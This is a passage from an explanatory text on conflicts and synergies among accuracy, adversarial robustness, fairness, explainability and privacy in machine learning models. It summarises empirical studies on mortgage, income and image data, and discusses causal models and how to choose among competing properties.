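Even among image classifiers, robust models are substantially less accurate in practice. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, where he could match every design exactly, the average gap was 8.5 points. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

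Some of this loss of accuracy comes from the way developers train robust models. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network got 99.8% of its training pictures right but only 83.5% of new ones, while an ordinary network got 93.8% of the new ones. The robust network had partly memorised its training set. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a standard remedy for memorising. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both figures rose, that network could not already have been at the limit of what the data allow.

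Adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there are few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits. As they added examples, the improvement shrank, and then adversarial training began to reduce accuracy.

### Studies that measure several properties at once

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) scored four types of model on eight datasets. The smallest dataset covered about 300 heart patients and the largest about 1.1 million US mortgage applications. The others covered income, poverty, credit, access to bank accounts, bank marketing and medical spending.

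They measured fairness with the disparate impact ratio. For fidelity, they took 50 random records and checked how well the importance LIME gave each feature matched that feature's effect on the model's confidence. For robustness, they took 20 random records in each run and averaged the size of the smallest change needed for an attack to succeed.

| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity of LIME | Robustness to attack |
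|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (adds decision trees one by one, each correcting earlier errors) | Best on 7 of 8 datasets | Often in the bottom two | Usually in the top two |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | Good on most datasets | Usually second | Usually in the top two |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | Relatively poor | Usually best | Relatively poor |
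| Small neural network | Usually poor | Usually worst | Often worst |

Fairness did not follow that ranking. On the mortgage data, the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 0.25 for logistic regression and 0.95 for gradient boosting. Lenders had actually approved 85.7% of Black applicants and 94.1% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.91, so logistic regression made the gap much wider. On the bank marketing data, two of the models were biased against younger people and the other two against older people.

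A bank that chose its mortgage model for explainability alone would probably have picked the logistic regression, which was much less fair and less robust than gradient boosting. This is good evidence that the properties need separate tests, but weaker evidence that they conflict, because the four models differ in many ways at once. LIME also explains a model by fitting a weighted sum, which suits logistic regression because it is built around one.

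Singh and colleagues came closer to testing for a conflict when they corrected the models' bias. They reweighted the training examples by each person's group and outcome, then retrained the models. Fairness improved substantially in every case. Accuracy fell a little for the tree-based models and often more for the neural network. Fidelity hardly changed except for the neural network, where it often fell. Robustness tended to fall, sometimes markedly, though it rose in a few cases.

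The robustness figures are rough. An average over 20 records has a standard error of more than a fifth of the standard deviation between records, so modest differences could be due to chance. A different attack might also have found smaller changes that worked and altered the ranking.

They also tested the models on people unlike those in the training data, for example on north-eastern states after training on the rest of the country. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% for some models, while fairness and robustness fell a lot. So a bank that moves into a new region should repeat all its tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

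Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, ran a more controlled experiment on a single dataset. Their models predicted which of 45,222 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, and sex was not an input. They trained each model in three ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a limit on the gap between men's and women's average scores. The attacker could alter six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives averages over three runs, all under attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

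| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Men's minus women's rate of "high earner" predictions | The same gap among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, normal | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.0 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with limit | 67.3% | 9.2 points | −2.7 points |
| Neural network, normal | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
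| Neural network, adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Neural network, adversarial with limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Robustness and fairness partly supported each other here. The attack widened the gap between men and women by 4.9 points in the normally trained logistic regression, but by only 0.7 points after adversarial training. Without an attack, adversarial training barely reduced the gap, from 19.0 to 18.5 points. The fairness limit cut the gap by about half, and both models still performed better under attack than they did with normal training.

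As a side effect, the limit made the neural network more likely to identify actual high earners as such if they were women, whereas before it had been more likely to do so if they were men. The logistic regression shows the same reversal, but it is smaller than the variation between runs. Rivas and Frank prove that equal rates of positive predictions do not constrain the gap between men and women among actual high earners at all, so a bank that enforces equal rates also has to measure that gap.

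With the tightest fairness limit tested, the logistic regression's overall gap shrank to just 0.25 points, but its balanced accuracy under attack fell to 59.0%. This was lower than with normal training and no defence, so the model had lost the whole benefit of adversarial training. The neural network, with the same data and limit, kept 67.0% and lost only part of that benefit.

Joint measurements like these are hard to find for language models. Tests of defences usually report whether the model stays useful, as the APEX tests did, but rarely report whether the defence changes how the model treats different groups or how faithful its reasoning is. For example, a filter against hidden instructions might reject more letters written in imperfect English, and a bank wouldn't learn this from the attack success rate.

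### Conflicts that come from techniques

Cresswell examined every pair of five properties and found published conflicts in both directions for each. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and lowers it more for some classes than for others. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) also mentions this possible cost. A class here is an answer, such as "will default", not a group of people, but the effect becomes a fairness problem if the model now misjudges more people in one group than in another.

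Correcting for fairness can also reduce robustness by leaving people closer to the line between approval and refusal. In the loan example, the applicant scored 2.8 against a cut-off of 3. If the bank lowers the cut-off for her group to 2.75, where the law allows this, she gets the loan by a margin of only 0.05. Reversing her result previously took a change of 0.04 in every feature, but now takes only about 0.01. If many people in her group have similar scores, the group's results become more fragile. Other corrections don't have this effect, and Cresswell cites one study in which carefully chosen corrections improved both fairness and robustness.

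The lower cut-off also weakens the explanation. The formula still fully explains the applicant's score, but not the decision, which now depends on her group too.

SiloBank's problem came from differentially private training, which protects the people in the training data. In ordinary training, each record changes the model's parameters, and records that the model fits badly change them most. The private method caps the size of each record's change and then adds noise. The model tends to fit people from small or unusual groups badly, so the cap removes more of their influence, and accuracy falls further for them. The noise can also make post-hoc explanations less faithful. Evidence about its effect on robustness is mixed.

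Defences against adversarial examples can expose the training data. A study that Cresswell cites tested six common defences, and each made it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Adversarial training fits the model closely around each training example, which probably leaves clearer evidence of whose records were used.

Cresswell set out to collect conflicts and says that positive interactions also exist, so we can't infer from his list how common conflicts are. But the list shows that developers can't assume improving one property will leave the others unchanged.

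### What explanations give away

An explanation can help someone copy a model that its owner wants to keep secret. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *b*

To copy the formula, a rival has to find 21 unknown numbers. If the lender returns a score for every application, he can find them all with 21 applications. One with every entry at zero gives him *b*, and 20 more, each with a different entry set to 1 and the rest at zero, let him work out the other numbers.

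Suppose the lender also explains each score by giving its gradient, which is how much the score would change per unit of each feature. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single query gives the rival all 20. He then gets *b* by subtracting the weighted features from the score. If the lender gave SHAP values instead, he would need two queries. Each SHAP value is a feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, so he can work out the weights by comparing two applications that differ in every feature.

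Withholding the explanations wouldn't protect the formula, because a rival would still need only 21 queries instead of one. The lender would do better to stop returning exact scores or to limit how many applications one person can submit. Explanations help a rival more when the model is a neural network. Its gradient changes from input to input, so one explanation doesn't reveal the whole model, but each explained answer gives the rival 21 numbers instead of one.

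This conflict arises mostly when access to explanations is unlimited. CK needed an explanation of one decision about herself, while a thief needs explanations of many invented cases. A lender can explain to people like CK the decisions made about them and still refuse to explain invented cases.

Explanations can also leak information about the people in the training data. LIME's local formula may differ for someone whose record was in that data, and Cresswell cites attacks that exploit the difference. If developers trained a model to predict depression using only patients with that diagnosis, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns that they have depression.

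### Properties that support one another

The best-known case of mutual support is that training a network to be robust can make its behaviour easier to explain. Tsipras and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected a network's loss. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that a person would notice, with no extra processing. When the researchers allowed large changes to the pictures, those that fooled a robust network often looked like real examples of the wrong class, while those that fooled an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the original.

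A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely on patterns that people can see. Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and they judged the maps by eye. The tests on networks with random weights showed that a map can look sensible and still be a poor guide to how a network works. Tsipras and colleagues also didn't test whether the clearer maps help anyone decide when to rely on the network. According to Cresswell, the benefit doesn't extend to all other kinds of data, and in some fields adversarial training makes explanations less faithful.

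Fairness and robustness can also be used together to identify cases that need attention. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025) found that predictions were consistently less accurate for people whose results were less robust. It proposes using a standard model for people with high fairness scores and a fairness-constrained model, which may be less accurate, for everyone else. Any loss of accuracy would then be limited to cases where the standard model was already unreliable.

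Developers may also avoid some conflicts through their choice of model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) starts from the idea behind Rudin's Rashomon set, that many different models are often about equally accurate. A developer can search among these for one that is also fairer, more robust or easier to read. In the mortgage data, two common types of model had ratios of 0.25 and 0.95, so the choice may make a large difference to fairness. But gradient boosting, the fairer of the two, tended to have poor LIME explanations, and the search may not find a model that is good at everything.

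### Can causal models remove the conflicts?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, offer a general account of why these properties conflict. Each property, they argue, is a demand that something stay the same when something else changes:

- Fairness requires a model's outputs to stay the same when a person's protected attribute changes.
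- Robustness requires its performance to stay the same when the environment changes.
- Privacy requires the model to stay nearly the same when one person's record leaves the training data.
- Explainability requires outputs to respond predictably to relevant changes and to ignore irrelevant ones.

A model can become more accurate by using any correlation that holds in the data. Conflicts arise when it needs a correlation for one purpose and has to ignore it for another. Blunt corrections make these conflicts worse because they suppress useful and harmful correlations alike. For example, Google's attempts to make the people in Gemini's pictures more diverse led to historically inaccurate images in 2024.

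Binkyte and colleagues want developers to draw a graph of causes and effects and block only the objectionable causal paths. In their example, a model predicts which of 6,000 simulated patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They count age's effect on readmission through laboratory results as legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through the patient's type of insurance as unfair. Differences between hospitals matter when they come from policy but not when they come from measurement quirks.

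One study compared five methods. Adding noise to every feature for privacy reduced accuracy and still let an attacker infer patients' insurance. Penalising differences between age groups improved fairness but reduced accuracy, because it also suppressed legitimate differences that came through laboratory results. A model that used only the laboratory results and the hospital as inputs did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method, which required less knowledge of the causal graph but trained on more hospitals, did best on a hospital that was not in any model's training data.

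The simulation makes the idea clear but is weak evidence that it works in practice, and Binkyte and colleagues list most of the reasons themselves:

- They tested one artificial world with one set of numbers, and gave the causal model the true graph. Real developers would have to guess the graph or infer it from data.
- They defined explainability as the share of the model's variation that comes from laboratory results and hospital. The causal model uses nothing else, so it gets a perfect score by definition.
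- Insurance type was both the unfair route and the secret that the attacker wanted, so removing it improved fairness and privacy together. Real problems may not be so convenient.
- Only the causal model received the hospital as an input. This probably explains how it could ignore insurance type, which does affect readmission in the simulation, and still be the most accurate.

A causal graph also doesn't show which routes are fair. Suppose discrimination at work lowers a group's wages, and lower wages lead to missed payments. The route from group to wages to default is causal, but people will disagree about whether a lender may use it. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025) suggests adjusting COMPAS for the heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, but a court would first need to know how much of the racial gap is due to that policing.

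The method also would not invalidate the proof about accuracy and robustness. In the artificial lending task, a graph could show the lender that the repayment record is the only input the attacker cannot alter. The lender would then know which classifier to choose, but it would still lose the five points. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts will remain. Their more modest claim, that causal models make the origin of these conflicts explicit, seems right.

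### Choosing when properties compete

One way to choose between systems is to combine each system's scores into a single number, but the result depends heavily on the formula used. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for explainability, robustness and fairness but 0.1 for security, while system B scores 0.65 on all four.

| | Average | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
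| System B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A has the higher average, although anyone could break into it. B has the higher harmonic mean, because low scores pull that measure down sharply. Requiring a minimum score above 0.1 would also favour B, provided B meets it.

Robustness researchers often use such composites. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods by their average accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports both this average and the harmonic mean. In that paper, training one method against stronger attacks raised its accuracy by 0.2 points on attacked pictures but lowered it by 4.5 points on ordinary ones. Both composites fell, which is fair because the loss was much larger than the gain.

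But averaging the two accuracies amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of all inputs. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinary network got 93.8% of ordinary pictures right and none of the attacked ones. Their most robust network got 84.7% and 52.3%. If a share *q* of the pictures are attacked, the robust network gets more right overall only when

52.3 · *q* > 9.1 · (1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is more than about 15%. If a mistake on an attacked picture costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, 1.7% is enough. A wildlife survey and a border checkpoint could therefore look at the same two networks and rightly choose differently. Bunzel reports the cost and the benefit of robustness separately and does not combine them, which leaves this choice to the people who know *q*.

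A bank that sets minimum thresholds instead may find that no version of a model meets them all. Suppose it required at least 70% balanced accuracy under attack and a gap between men and women of no more than 10 points. Of Rivas and Frank's two models with the fairness limit, the logistic regression would fail because its accuracy under attack is 67.3%, and the neural network would pass with 71.1% accuracy and a 9.6-point gap. So it is worth trying another type of model before relaxing a threshold. The bank would also need a threshold for the gap among actual high earners, or it would miss the reversal.

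Developers need a basis for choosing thresholds and weights. Cresswell advises them to work with the system's users and the people it will assess to list and rank the relevant properties before building anything. The developers should then write automated tests for each property and run all of them after every change. SiloBank would have caught its mistake this way. Ranking the properties beforehand also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a property as unimportant after its model fails the tests for it.

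The people affected by AI systems rank the properties differently from one use to another. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave each of 777 Americans a case about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Participants chose between options such as a hiring system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct, and one that favours nobody but is often wrong. Their choices depended strongly on the case. Many also treated the properties as connected, and counted a biased or manipulated result as inaccurate.

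The researchers removed the option of no preference, so participants had to accept some conflict, even where a better model might have avoided it. The study is therefore better evidence that priorities vary with the setting than evidence about which sacrifices people would accept.

I̶n three of the four cases, participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker to an automated one.

That is always an option when no system meets the thresholds, but the human decision-makers, like Amsterdam's caseworkers, should have to meet them too.
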